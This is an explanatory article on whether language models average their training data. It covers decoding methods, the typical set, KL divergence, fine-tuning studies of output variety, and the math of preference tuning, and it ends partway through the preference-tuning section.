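# Whether language models drift toward typical text, and how fine-tuning changes how representative they are

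## What "typical" and "representative" mean here

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words or parts of words, and a model usually has tens of thousands of them in its vocabulary. A second, much simpler program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude work this way. Their developers first train a model to predict the text in a very large collection, called the training corpus, and then train it further to follow instructions and give answers people like.

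Many readers find chatbot prose bland. A popular explanation is that a language model writes the average of its training data, and some add that fine-tuning makes the blandness worse. Both claims depend on what words like "average", "typical" and "representative" mean. These words have several meanings, and the same output can be typical in one sense and very unusual in another.

### How a probability becomes a word

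A good model puts nearly all the probability on one token after "The capital of France is", but spreads it over many tokens after "The story begins with". *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) gives these examples and compares the next step to throwing a dart at a line divided into one piece per token, with each piece's length proportional to the token's probability. Sampling means drawing a token at random according to the model's probabilities, as the dart does. Greedy choice means always taking the most probable token, which has the longest piece. Temperature is a setting, T, that adjusts the probabilities before sampling by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. If two options have probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 98.8% and 1.2%, and a temperature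 of 2 changes them to 75% and 25%.

Only sampling at temperature 1, with no token excluded, produces text with exactly the model's own probabilities. Chat services seldom do this because implausible tokens are likely to turn up in long answers. If such tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token answer is almost certain to contain at least one, and a single absurd word can derail everything after it because the model continues from it. Services therefore usually exclude the least likely tokens, for instance by sampling only from the smallest group whose probabilities add up to 90% or 95%. Some narrowing thus happens after the model has computed its probabilities, so a bland answer is weak evidence about training. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, attributes most consensus-style output to product choices: low temperature, uniform prompts,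 and tuning that favours generic phrasing.

### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages, each starting from the model the previous stage produced. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, gives a current example, a group of models whose first stage used about 22 trillion tokens.

Pretraining, the first stage, adjusts the model to give more probability to each token that comes next in real text. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but has no particular tendency to answer questions.

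Supervised fine-tuning comes next and uses the same objective on a much smaller set of example answers. *Controllable AI* (2026) says it mostly draws out and formats abilities that the base model already has. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, point out that the people who compile the examples include only helpful responses, so the distribution of those responses need not match the pretraining corpus. A model that imitated the examples perfectly would have moved away from the corpus to the extent that the examples differ from it.

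Preference tuning trains the model to give answers that people, or a second model fitted to people's judgements, score higher, rather than to imitate text. The two best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization. A model trained only to maximize the score would do best by putting all the probability on the highest-scoring answer, so developers add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with.

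Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks also rewards the model's own attempts, but the reward comes from a program that tests whether a proof is valid or a piece of code runs correctly. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) uses this method instead of human feedback because every prompt in its training set could be checked unambiguously, so there was no need to train a separate and possibly noisy model of human judgement.

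A tuned model is one that has gone through any of this further training, so the term covers models trained in very different ways. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning, builders of reasoning and agent models often skip preference tuning. The K2-Horizon team used a preference method on its small models, but it mined the training pairs from the models' own outputs to stop them falling into repetitive loops, so the preferences had little to do with anyone's taste. Anyone who blames human raters for a tuned model's habits needs to know first whether raters took part in its training.

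### The average of what?

Lin lists "the average of the internet, edited for tone" among the slogans people repeat about language models. Versions of it are easy to find. A listener who wrote to the screenwriter John August reasoned that because ChatGPT's training data is roughly the last twenty years of the internet, ChatGPT must be "about as smart as the average writer on the Internet". Monokai's *A Most Comfortable Dead End*, an essay on a personal site, calls the language model "an averaging engine" whose centre of gravity is the middle, by which it means the most likely next word. The blog Still Water says the model collects possible answers "near the query average", so a question about the capital of Heian Japan returns Kyoto.

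However, these versions confuse the middle answer with the most likely one. The program outputs Kyoto because Kyoto has most of the probability. Kyoto is not halfway between Tokyo and Seoul, and no step in the program computes a midpoint between answers.

The best-known variant is about fine-tuning data. In November 2024 Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, advised people to think of asking an AI as "asking the average data labeler" on the internet, in a post that Willison (2024) reproduced. Data labelers are the people who write and grade example answers for AI companies. Karpathy's example, as reported in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher explains what "Ask the AI" really means*, was a request for the top ten sights in Amsterdam. He said the model's answer follows the way labelers answered similar questions, and that if their data has no such question, the model produces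 something statistically similar. This variant is in tension with the internet version, since a model that has come to resemble its labelers has become less like typical web pages.

In *Galton's Law of Mediocrity*, Keon, Karim and colleagues (2025) propose a mechanism for the claim. They argue that training models to maximise the likelihood of the next token makes them favour common continuations and suppress rare ones, so their output converges on safe phrases, and that tuning on human feedback then makes it even less surprising. To test this, they had several leading chat models shorten 1,045 advertising ideas in three steps and then expand them again. Metaphor and humour disappeared early while the product message survived, and the entropy of the wording, a measure of variety, fell from 5.31 in the originals to between 3.3 and 4.2 in the shortest versions. The experiment is a poor test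 of the mechanism. In the last shortening step, the researchers asked the models to cut the text by about 95%, to a sentence or two, which leaves little room for varied wording or anything besides the product. They also compared the results with the original advertisements, but summaries by human copywriters would have been a fairer benchmark. And because all the models had been tuned, the experiment could not have shown that next-token training caused the blandness, even without these other problems.

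The contrary view holds that a base model reproduces the whole distribution of its training text, so common phrases should appear often and rare ones rarely. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) treats pretraining as density estimation, which means recovering a probability distribution from samples. The ideal base model would match the training distribution exactly, although this would take a prohibitively large amount of data. Aboulalaâ gives the example of a continuation that is correct in 45% of contexts. A program that writes it 45% of the time represents it correctly, while one that writes it every time over-represents it. Lin lists "average of the internet" as a misconception because it confuses the distribution a model has learned with the samples a particular product draws from it.

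### Four things people call typical

Suppose you toss a coin 100 times, with a 90% chance of heads on each toss. Over many such runs, the mean and median number of heads are both 90. The mode is the single most probable outcome, which for the whole sequence is 100 heads in a row, because heads is more likely than tails on every toss. Yet the probability of that sequence is 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000. An ordinary run has about ten tails, and roughly 94% of runs have between five and fifteen.

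Any one sequence with ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less likely than all heads. But there are about 17 trillion such sequences, so together they come up about 5,000 times as often as all heads.

Information theory calls the large group of ordinary sequences the typical set. Its definition uses entropy, the average surprise per toss, which for this coin is H = 0.469 bits. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) counts a sequence of N tosses as typical if its probability lies between 2^(−N(H+ε)) and 2^(−N(H−ε)), where ε is a small tolerance. A run with ten tails averages exactly 0.469 bits per toss. All heads averages 0.152, which is too predictable to qualify unless ε is large. As N grows, the typical set holds nearly all the probability, and the mode usually stays outside it.

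The same happens with text. Yoshida (2023), in *Making the Most of your Model*, recounts a 2019 experiment in which Stahlberg and Byrne searched for a translation system's most probable output. For 51.8% of the sentences, it was an empty string. One explanation is that a long sentence has many acceptable translations, so each gets only a small share of the probability. If the training data contains even a few blank translations by mistake, a blank can be more probable than any single real translation and still almost never appear in a sample. Yoshida argues that a perfect model of such data would have the same useless mode.

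The idea of a typical set applies only loosely to language. The theorem behind it assumes a source whose long-run behaviour is stable, and *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) notes that a language model that ends its texts does not meet that condition. The mode also depends on what one counts. In the coin example, the most likely sequence of tosses has no tails, but the most likely *number* of tails is ten. The mode may well be what most people would say when the answer is one word, but for a whole essay it could be something nobody would write.

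Texts also have no direct mean, because they cannot be added up and divided. Researchers can average a number taken from each text, such as its length or a reader's rating, and they can find a median once the texts have an order. Neither has to resemble any real case. If 45 people rate a film 1 and 55 rate it 6, the mean is 3.75, a rating nobody gave. The mode is 6, but a program that sampled faithfully would return a mixture of 1s and 6s, which no single rating could represent.

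### Representative of what?

Outputs are representative when their distribution resembles that of some reference. Three references are common. The first is the training corpus. The second is human writing of a given kind, such as news reports or short stories, regardless of its share of the corpus. The third is a human population, which survey researchers use to test whether a model's answers match those that, for example, the adults of one country would give.

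A model can match one of these without matching another. Wagner and Abend illustrate the gap between text and the world with an earlier study, which found that language models were biased toward calling bananas green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Such a model may accurately reflect what people write and still be wrong about the color of bananas. Opinions have the same problem, because people choose which of their views to write down.

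The corpus also gives people very unequal weight. Imagine a town of 100 residents in which ten enthusiasts write nine posts each and the other ninety residents write ten posts between them. If the enthusiasts all prefer tea and everybody else prefers coffee, 90% of the posts favour tea even though 90% of the residents favour coffee. Longer documents also get more weight. Aboulalaâ explains that developers join documents into one long stream and cut it into blocks of fixed size for training, so a long article fills several blocks and a short one shares a block with others. People who write nothing have no weight. Developers also affect the weighting when they choose which sources to collect and which to discard. Lin concludes that undoing the tuning would not recover a value-neutral baseline, since pretraining already reflects the omissions and sampling biases of its data.

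So a base model that reproduced its corpus perfectly would misrepresent the town's taste in drinks. Tuning that pulled the model away from the corpus could make it more representative of the residents or less, and we cannot tell which by measuring only how far it moved.

### Losing spread and moving away

Outputs can fail to match a reference in two different ways. In the table below, which uses invented data, 100 people score a film from 1 to 6, and two models each produce 100 scores for it.

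| | People (reference) | Narrowed model | Moved model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 1 | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| Score 2 | 20% | 5% | 10% |
| Score 3 | 40% | 80% | 20% |
| Score 4 | 20% | 5% | 40% |
| Score 5 | 10% | 5% | 20% |
| Score 6 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Mean score | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Standard deviation (spread) | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Total variation distance | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| KL divergence, people first | 0 | 0.6 bits | infinite |
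| KL divergence, model first | 0 | 0.5 bits | infinite |

The narrowed model has the right mean but too little spread, so a researcher who compared only means would miss the error. Comparing only spreads would miss the error in the moved model, which has exactly the right spread but a mean one point too high.

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. For the narrowed model the differences are 5, 15, 40, 15, 5 and 0 percentage points, which add up to 80, so the distance is 40 points, or 0.40. A value of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they have no outcome in common. The distance is also the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of outcomes. The narrowed model gives a score of 3 in 80% of cases, against 40% for people, and the moved model gives a 4 or higher in 70% of cases,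 against 30% for people. Both gaps are 40 points, so the two models have the same total variation distance even though they fail in different ways. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) uses this measure to score models against targets that the experimenters set, such as answering A 30% of the time and B 70%. A model that always answered B would be at a distance of 0.30.

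Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence depends on which distribution comes first. The divergence from P to Q is the average, weighted by P's probabilities, of the logarithm of P's probability divided by Q's for each outcome. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, interpret it in the usual way, as the expected number of extra bits needed to encode samples from P with a code designed for Q. For the narrowed model, the divergence with people first is 0.1 + 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.6 bits. With the model first, it is 0.5 bits.

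The direction of the divergence determines which mistakes are penalised most. With people first, the penalty is heaviest when a model leaves out things people do. The moved model never gives the score of 1 that ten people gave, so its divergence is infinite. Putting the model first most heavily penalises doing what people never do, so the moved model's scores of 6 make this divergence infinite too. Real language models give every token at least a minute probability, so in practice the figures are large rather than infinite, and they are sensitive to rare events. If just one person in a thousand had scored the film 6, the moved model's divergence with the model first would drop from infinity to just under 1 bit. Pretraining minimises the divergence with the corpus first, so it heavily penalises giving real text a probability at or near zero.

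*Beyond Averages* (2026) compared model and human answers to a shopping survey. Several models tracked how people's choice of brand changed from one promotion to the next, with correlations above 0.85, but lost most of the variety in human answers within each condition. Researchers call this mode collapse when the loss of variety is large relative to the text or people in question. Forum posts in 2022 applied the term to tuned language models.

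The same contrast applies to tuning a base model, if the table's first column is read as the base model's own distribution. Sharpening gives more probability to text the base model already favoured, as in the narrowed column, while a shift gives more to text it rarely produced, as with the moved model's scores of 6. *What Broke & Why* describes reinforcement learning as sharpening, "a sculptor, not a source", on the ground that training cannot reward an attempt the model never makes. The difference between sharpening and a shift is a matter of degree, because a base model gives almost all text at least a small probability. One round of tuning can also do both, for instance by moving a model to a new style and leaving it little variety within that style.

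Even mild sharpening adds up over a long text. A temperature of 0.5 turns the 90% coin into a 98.8% coin, which is a small change for a single toss. Over 100 tosses, though, it raises the chance of getting all heads from about 1 in 38,000 to about 29%.

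## Does a model trained to predict text average its data?

The training objective gives the best score to a model that reproduces the whole distribution of its data, including the rare parts, so it does not reward averaging. But real models fall short of this, and the usual methods of generating text from them favour common text.

### What the objective rewards

Suppose a certain passage in the training data continues with "rain" 50% of the time, "snow" 30% and "hail" 20%. At each step of pretraining, the model incurs a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. If it gave "hail" a probability of 0.2, the penalty when "hail" comes up is 2.3 bits. Researchers call the average penalty the cross-entropy, and pretraining adjusts the model to make it as small as possible. For a data distribution p and a model distribution q,

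H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x) = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The first term on the right is the entropy of the data, which does not depend on the model. The second is the KL divergence with the data first, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The cross-entropy is therefore lowest when the model matches the data. In the example, a model with the correct probabilities has an average penalty of 1.49 bits. A model that puts 98% on "rain" and 1% on each of the others has an average penalty of 3.34 bits, because it gets a large penalty half the time, when another word comes next.

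The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so a model that matched the data's next-token probabilities at every step would also match its probabilities for whole texts. If a sentence accounted for one in a million sentences in the corpus, the model would produce it about once per million sentences when sampled at temperature 1.

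Other objectives do produce averages. A program that predicts a single number and is penalized by squared error does best by giving the mean. In the earlier example of a film that people rated either 1 or 6, it would learn to answer 3.75. A program that earns a point for each exact guess does best by always giving the most likely answer. Always guessing "rain" is right 50% of the time, while sampling from the correct probabilities is right only 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of the time. Wagner and Abend point out that guessing accurately conflicts with matching the distribution of the data. Samples from an ideal model have the same distribution as the original data, but a program that always gives its best guess repeats the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt.

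They also describe a case in which the data consists of best guesses. If people who predict the toss of a biased coin always name the more likely side, a faithful model of their answers will always name it too, because the text it learned from contains no other answer.

### Errors in the rare cases

A real model learns from a limited sample, which contains few examples of rare text. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) tested LSTMs and transformers on a language whose exact probabilities were known. Both gave too little probability to sequences drawn from the language, especially rarer ones. This is direct evidence that a model can under-represent rare text before anyone adjusts how it generates text.

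The study also found that the networks gave too much probability to rare malformed sequences. This error makes samples odder rather than blander. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found something similar in GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters. Text sampled from its unmodified probabilities used rare words slightly more often than human text did. The sampled text's perplexity, the number of equally likely options that would give the same average surprise per token, was 22.7, against 12.4 for human text. The researchers attributed this to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that each have a low probability but together receive too much of the total.

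These errors build up over a long text, because the model continues from its own odd words. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) tracked the entropy of each successive word that an LSTM and GPT-2 generated. It drifted upward for both models, whereas a well-calibrated model's entropy would have stayed level. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, 2025) measured models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and found that large ones accumulate this error at about the same rate as small ones. Cao suggests this as one reason people cut off similar amounts of the distribution for large and small models.

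So unmodified samples from a base model tend to be too unusual, if anything. The strongest argument that default generation favours common text is that the cut-offs services use to keep out nonsense also remove good but rare text.

### How decoding settings favour common text

Decoding is the step that turns probabilities into a choice of token. The table applies five decoding methods to the weather example.

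| Method | "rain" | "snow" | "hail" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Locally typical sampling, τ = 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Greedy choice | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability, which gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each by their total, 0.38, gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. "Hail" loses almost half its share. Rarer words lose a larger fraction of theirs, so a word that was 50 times less likely than "rain" becomes 2,500 times less likely. Still, as Aboulalaâ notes, temperature never brings a probability down to zero, so it does not remove the tail.

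Top-p sampling, the usual name for the 90% or 95% cut-off described earlier, does remove it. Holtzman and colleagues introduced this method as nucleus sampling. In the example, "rain" and "snow" have a combined probability of 0.8, which is enough for a threshold of 0.75, so the method drops "hail" and rescales the other two. The older top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens, k. Holtzman and colleagues argue that no fixed number suits every context, because a small k makes text generic where hundreds of words would fit, and a large k allows nonsense where only one or two would.

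*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical reason why such cut-offs work. It proves that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a true probability above zero, meaning it could occur in real text. Some tokens that could occur in real text may also fall below the threshold and be discarded.

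Locally typical sampling is based on the hypothesis that each word in human language tends to carry close to the expected amount of information. The method keeps the tokens whose surprise is closest to the entropy of the next-token distribution, adding them until their total probability is at least τ. In the example, the entropy is 1.49 bits, and the surprises of "rain", "snow" and "hail" are 1.00, 1.74 and 2.32 bits. "Snow" is closest, so a low threshold keeps only "snow" and excludes "rain", the most probable word. In support of the hypothesis, *Locally Typical Sampling* reports that when a model scored human text, the difference between each word's surprise and the entropy at that point centred on roughly zero.

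*How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) compared 37 decoding settings on a more recent model, Llama-3.2-3B. Under each setting, the model wrote a counterpart to each of 2,000 human texts from 11 domains. One of its measures of word variety is the average number of words a text runs before the share of distinct words falls below 72%. The table shows some of the results.

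| Source of text | Word variety | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 94.6 | 14.3 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 28.2 | 2.6 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 38.5 | 4.1 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 70.2 | 11.1 |
| Temperature 1.0 | 121.4 | 38.1 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 684.8 | 612.5 |
| Top-p, p = 0.5 | 28.8 | 2.7 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 69.8 | 10.4 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 83.7 | 19.1 |
| Locally typical, τ = 0.95 | 87.5 | 19.7 |

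Unmodified sampling produced more word variety than human writing, as it had with GPT-2, while lower temperatures produced much less. A temperature of 0.7 cut word variety to about 40% of the human level. This only measures variety within each text, so a model could use a rich vocabulary and still tell much the same story every time.

Raising the temperature is a poor way to recover rare text. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) scored models on precision, which is how much of their output is plausible, and recall, which is how much of the reference text's range they cover. Lowering the temperature improved precision in all but one set-up and always reduced recall. Raising it improved recall little or not at all on story-writing and programming tasks, and recall eventually fell as the temperature rose further. A higher temperature makes nonsense more likely along with good rare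 text, because it adjusts each token's probability based only on that probability.

Two recent results suggest that better decoding methods are possible. Cao proves that one could in theory lower a model's entropy without worsening its cross-entropy, given a way to predict the entropy of the text still to come. Ahmed and Singh built a similar method, EPIC, which weighs each candidate token by how uncertain the text after it would be. In creative writing and summarization, EPIC's output was more diverse than that of the usual methods, and a language model judge chose it more often.

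Decoding explains much less of the mismatch in tuned models. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* varied the decoding settings on 13 test questions. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 reduced the total variation distance from the target answers only from 0.490 to 0.463, and changing top-p made even less difference, so most of the mismatch must have been in the models' own probabilities.

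### Why the most probable text can be dull, repetitive or empty

Greedy choice picks the most probable next token without accounting for later ones, so it can miss the most probable text as a whole. Beam search searches more widely by keeping several partial texts, extending each by one token, and retaining the extensions with the highest total probability.

Yoshida shows how the mode can be dull even when the model is perfect. In the example, each position in a four-word sentence such as "Joe eats delicious toast" has one common word with a probability of 10% and 90 rare words with a probability of 1% each. About 66% of sentences contain only rare words, but the most probable sentence consists of the four common words and has a probability of one in 10,000. Yoshida adds that such a mode can be useful. It may suit a technical manual better than a novel, and if each sentence of a text has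 a small chance of containing a typing error, the most probable text has no errors.

Repetition is the best-known failure. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue 5,000 web passages for up to 200 tokens and counted the continuations that ended in a phrase repeated at least three times. The rate was 74% with greedy decoding, 29% with a 16-way beam search and 0.36% with top-p sampling at 0.95, compared with 0.28% in human text. They also found that each repetition of a phrase makes another repetition more likely.

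Human text was also much less probable per token than beam-search text. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this is because people avoid stating the obvious. If so, choosing the most probable text would not work with larger models either. In their human evaluation, top-p sampling scored 0.97 and unmodified sampling 0.67 on a measure that combines readers' judgements with statistical likeness to human text. Any method that rules out most tokens scores nearly zero on this measure, so they had to mix in 10% of the original distribution to get a meaningful score.

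*Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, links loops to activity inside the model that becomes confined to a small region. Standard decoding typically collapsed near an entropy of 2.0 nats per token, or about 2.9 bits. Damping the self-reinforcing directions in the model's stored state made it possible to generate stable text at 0.8 nats.

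Empty modes also occur outside the translation system described earlier. GPT-2 stopped immediately when Holtzman and colleagues widened the beam to 64 or more. The stray blanks in Yoshida's explanation occur in real data such as Europarl, a collection of European Parliament translations often used to train translation systems. In its German–English part, about 0.39% of the 1.9 million pairs have a German text but a blank English one. At that rate, a blank becomes more probable than any single translation once a sentence has more than 256 equally good translations. Eight two-way choices of wording are enough to produce 256. Deleting the blanks would leave other truncated examples, such as a five-word German phrase translated as "And".

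Since ordinary sampling seldom runs into the mode, a dull or empty one is not evidence that the model has learned an average.

### Can further training restore the right variety?

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) tests how cross-entropy training affects variety. It measures variety by collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. For a distribution p, this chance is the sum of the squared probabilities, C(p) = Σ p(x)². The correct weather distribution has a collision probability of 0.38, and the version at temperature 0.5 has 0.50.

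The collision ratio, R, is the model's collision probability divided by the target's. A ratio of 1 means the right amount of variety, a higher ratio means too little, and a lower ratio means too much. The cooled weather model has a ratio of 0.50/0.38, or 1.32. Skobelev and colleagues instead use the average similarity of two answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, when exact matches are too rare to count, as with whole programs.

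To see where a gap comes from, imagine training many copies of a model, each on a fresh sample of data. Let b(x) be the bias, the copies' average probability for x minus the true one. The expected gap then splits into three parts:

E[C(q)] − C(p) = variance + squared bias + 2 Σ p(x) b(x).

The variance is the total variation in the fitted probabilities from copy to copy. Suppose the target is a fair coin and half the copies learn 60% heads while the other half learn 40%. Their average is right, so the bias is zero, but every copy has a collision probability of 0.52 instead of 0.50. So random error alone makes models slightly too narrow on average.

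The last part, the alignment term, is positive when the bias adds probability mainly to answers that are already common in the target, and negative when it takes probability away from them. A model that gives each of the three weather words one-third has a squared bias of 0.047 and an alignment term of −0.093. With no variance, its collision probability is 0.047 below the target's, so its answers are too varied.

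Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on the size of the gap:

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q), with the divergence in nats.

The proof treats collision as the average of a similarity score over pairs of answers. Because the score lies between 0 and 1, its averages under two distributions of pairs differ by at most the total variation distance between them. Pinsker's inequality limits this distance to the square root of half the KL divergence for pairs. The divergence for pairs is twice the divergence for single answers, so the gap in collision is at most the square root of the single-answer divergence. For the cooled weather model, this limit is 0.25 and the actual gap is 0.12. Cross-entropy training reduces the same divergence, so a model that gets close enough to its target must also have nearly the right variety.

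A collision ratio of 1 shows that a model's answers have the right amount of variety, but not that the answers are right. In the film example from the previous section, the moved model has a ratio of exactly 1 even though its scores are a point too high.

The first experiment used two artificial languages with known probabilities, in which each token depends on the 16 before it. For each language, Skobelev and colleagues trained 100 small models at each of 100 sample sizes. In one setting, the models started from random weights and spread their probability widely, with an average collision ratio of about 0.24. They were still too varied after training on the smallest samples, but were too narrow at most sample sizes.

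In the other setting, the researchers first trained the models to favour 32 common tokens, which gave a starting ratio of about 5.2. Fine-tuning on 500 sequences reduced it to about 4.5. The alignment term was positive only at intermediate sample sizes and never made up more than 31% of the gap, so variance and squared bias accounted for most of the narrowing. In both settings, larger samples eventually brought variety closer to the target.

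**Opinion surveys.** The second experiment fine-tuned four language models on answers to the General Social Survey (GSS), the World Values Survey (WVS) and the American National Election Studies (ANES). Each prompt described a person by traits such as age, sex, region and education, and asked the model to choose an answer by its letter. The experiment then compared the model's probabilities for the listed answers with how often two people with those traits gave the same answer.

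In the third experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the same four models on Python programs from CodeNet, a collection of solutions to programming problems. They used only programs that had passed the problems' tests. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem before fine-tuning and 32 after. The researchers compared the programs' structure by counting the edits needed to turn one into another, ignoring comments, formatting and variable names.

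The table shows median collision ratios before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on all available training data. The CodeNet figures compare each model on the same problems at both stages.

| Model | GSS | WVS | ANES | CodeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 2.11 → 1.00 | 2.42 → 1.00 | 2.05 → 0.99 | 1.04 → 0.97 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 2.28 → 1.01 | 2.92 → 1.01 | 2.53 → 1.01 | 1.64 → 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5, 2B | 0.99 → 0.99 | 1.04 → 1.02 | 1.10 → 1.01 | 0.74 → 0.92 |
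| Qwen 3.5, 4B | 1.61 → 1.00 | 2.02 → 1.01 | 1.77 → 1.01 | 0.84 → 1.00 |

All four models were already instruction-tuned. Skobelev and colleagues call them "base" models only because they had not yet been fine-tuned in the study. The high starting ratios therefore cannot show that pretraining makes models narrow. The results do show that supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same objective as pretraining, can undo a tuned model's narrowness when the examples come from the population it should represent.

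With small samples, the smaller Qwen model's ratio on the GSS rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before it recovered. Beyond roughly 3,000 examples, all twelve combinations of model and survey stayed within 10% of the right ratio.

The survey answers also became more accurate. Their median total variation distance from the human answers fell from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11, but that comparison included people whose answers were in the training data. Among people whose answers the researchers didn't use to train the model or check its progress, the final distances were larger, at 0.19 to 0.28. Some of these groups had only about five answers per question, too few to give a precise target. The collision ratios for these people were still close to 1, at 1.03 to 1.08.

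The CodeNet results are harder to interpret. The similarity measure counted only programs that Python could parse, which made up 13.5% of the larger Qwen model's output at the start and 89.7% at the end. The models also ran with different default settings, including a reasoning mode that only the larger Qwen model used, so their starting ratios are not strictly comparable. The smaller Gemma model barely improved, going from 3.5% above the right ratio to 2.9% below it.

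In both experiments with human data, the researchers held out people or programs but not whole questions or problems, so a model could learn how answers to a particular question vary without learning how much people disagree about a new one.

The survey answers were also single letters, so errors could not build up from token to token. For longer answers, the theoretical limit on the gap grows with the square root of length if the average error per token stays the same. With a divergence of 0.01 nats per token, a 300-token answer has a total divergence of 3 nats and a limit of about 1.7, which rules nothing out because collision probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is not very informative for their CodeNet programs, which can run to hundreds of tokens.

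The four models all had 4 billion parameters or fewer, so the experiments also don't show whether much larger models would need more or less data. None of the models wrote essays or stories, the kinds of text that readers most often complain are bland.

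## How preference tuning changes the distribution, in theory

Supervised fine-tuning pulls a model toward the distribution of its examples. In preference tuning, developers instead choose a reward and a penalty, which together determine the optimal distribution through an exact formula. That distribution can be a sharper version of the base model's or quite different from it, depending on what raters reward and how weak the penalty is.

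### The best distribution for a given reward

Let p(y) be the probability that the starting model gives to a whole answer y, and q(y) the probability that the tuned model gives it. The reward R(y) is a number for how much raters like the answer. Preference tuning tries to make this total as large as possible:

Σ q(y) R(y) − β KL(q‖p).

The first part is the average reward. The second is the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the positive number β sets how heavily it counts. In practice the starting model can already follow instructions (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), but the examples below start from a base model for simplicity.

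*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the solution. At the best q, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. So the derivative of the total with respect to q(y), which is R(y) − β log(q(y)/p(y)) − β, must be the same for every answer. Solving for q(y) gives

q(y) = p(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

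where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer keeps its base probability as a starting point, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Dividing the formula for answer A by the formula for answer B removes Z:

q(A)/q(B) = p(A)/p(B) × exp((R(A) − R(B))/β).

Only differences in reward matter, and a small β magnifies them.

When developers fit the reward to raters' choices between pairs of answers, they usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))). Under this model, raters pick A about 73% of the time when its reward is 1 higher than B's.

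Direct preference optimization trains toward the same q without a separate reward model. Solving the formula for the reward gives R(y) = β log(q(y)/p(y)) + β log Z. The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. The method therefore replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry model with β log(q(y)/p(y)) and adjusts q to make the raters' recorded choices as likely as possible. Given enough comparisons and a flexible enough model, this leads to the same distribution. With few comparisons, the data provide little information about answers that nobody compared, and the two methods can produce different distributions.

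### Sharpening and shift in numbers

Suppose a base model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Raters consider them equally good but have a liking for familiar text, so the reward contains α log p(y), where α is the strength of that liking. Since exp(α log p(y)/β) equals p(y) to the power α/β, the formula becomes

q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β).

If α/β is 2, tuning cubes the probabilities, giving 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008. Dividing by their total, 0.160, gives 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The order is the same, but the most common answer is now more likely and the others are less likely.

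For a single choice, this is the same as a temperature of one-third. For longer text the effect can be much stronger, because the power applies to the probability of the whole answer. For example, a base model might begin a joke one way 40% of the time, always with the same punchline, and another way 60% of the time, with ten equally likely punchlines. Applying a temperature of one-third at each step would give the second opening 77% of the probability. But the single joke with the first opening has a probability of 0.4, and each of the ten others has only 0.06, so cubing the probabilities of whole jokes gives that single joke 97%.

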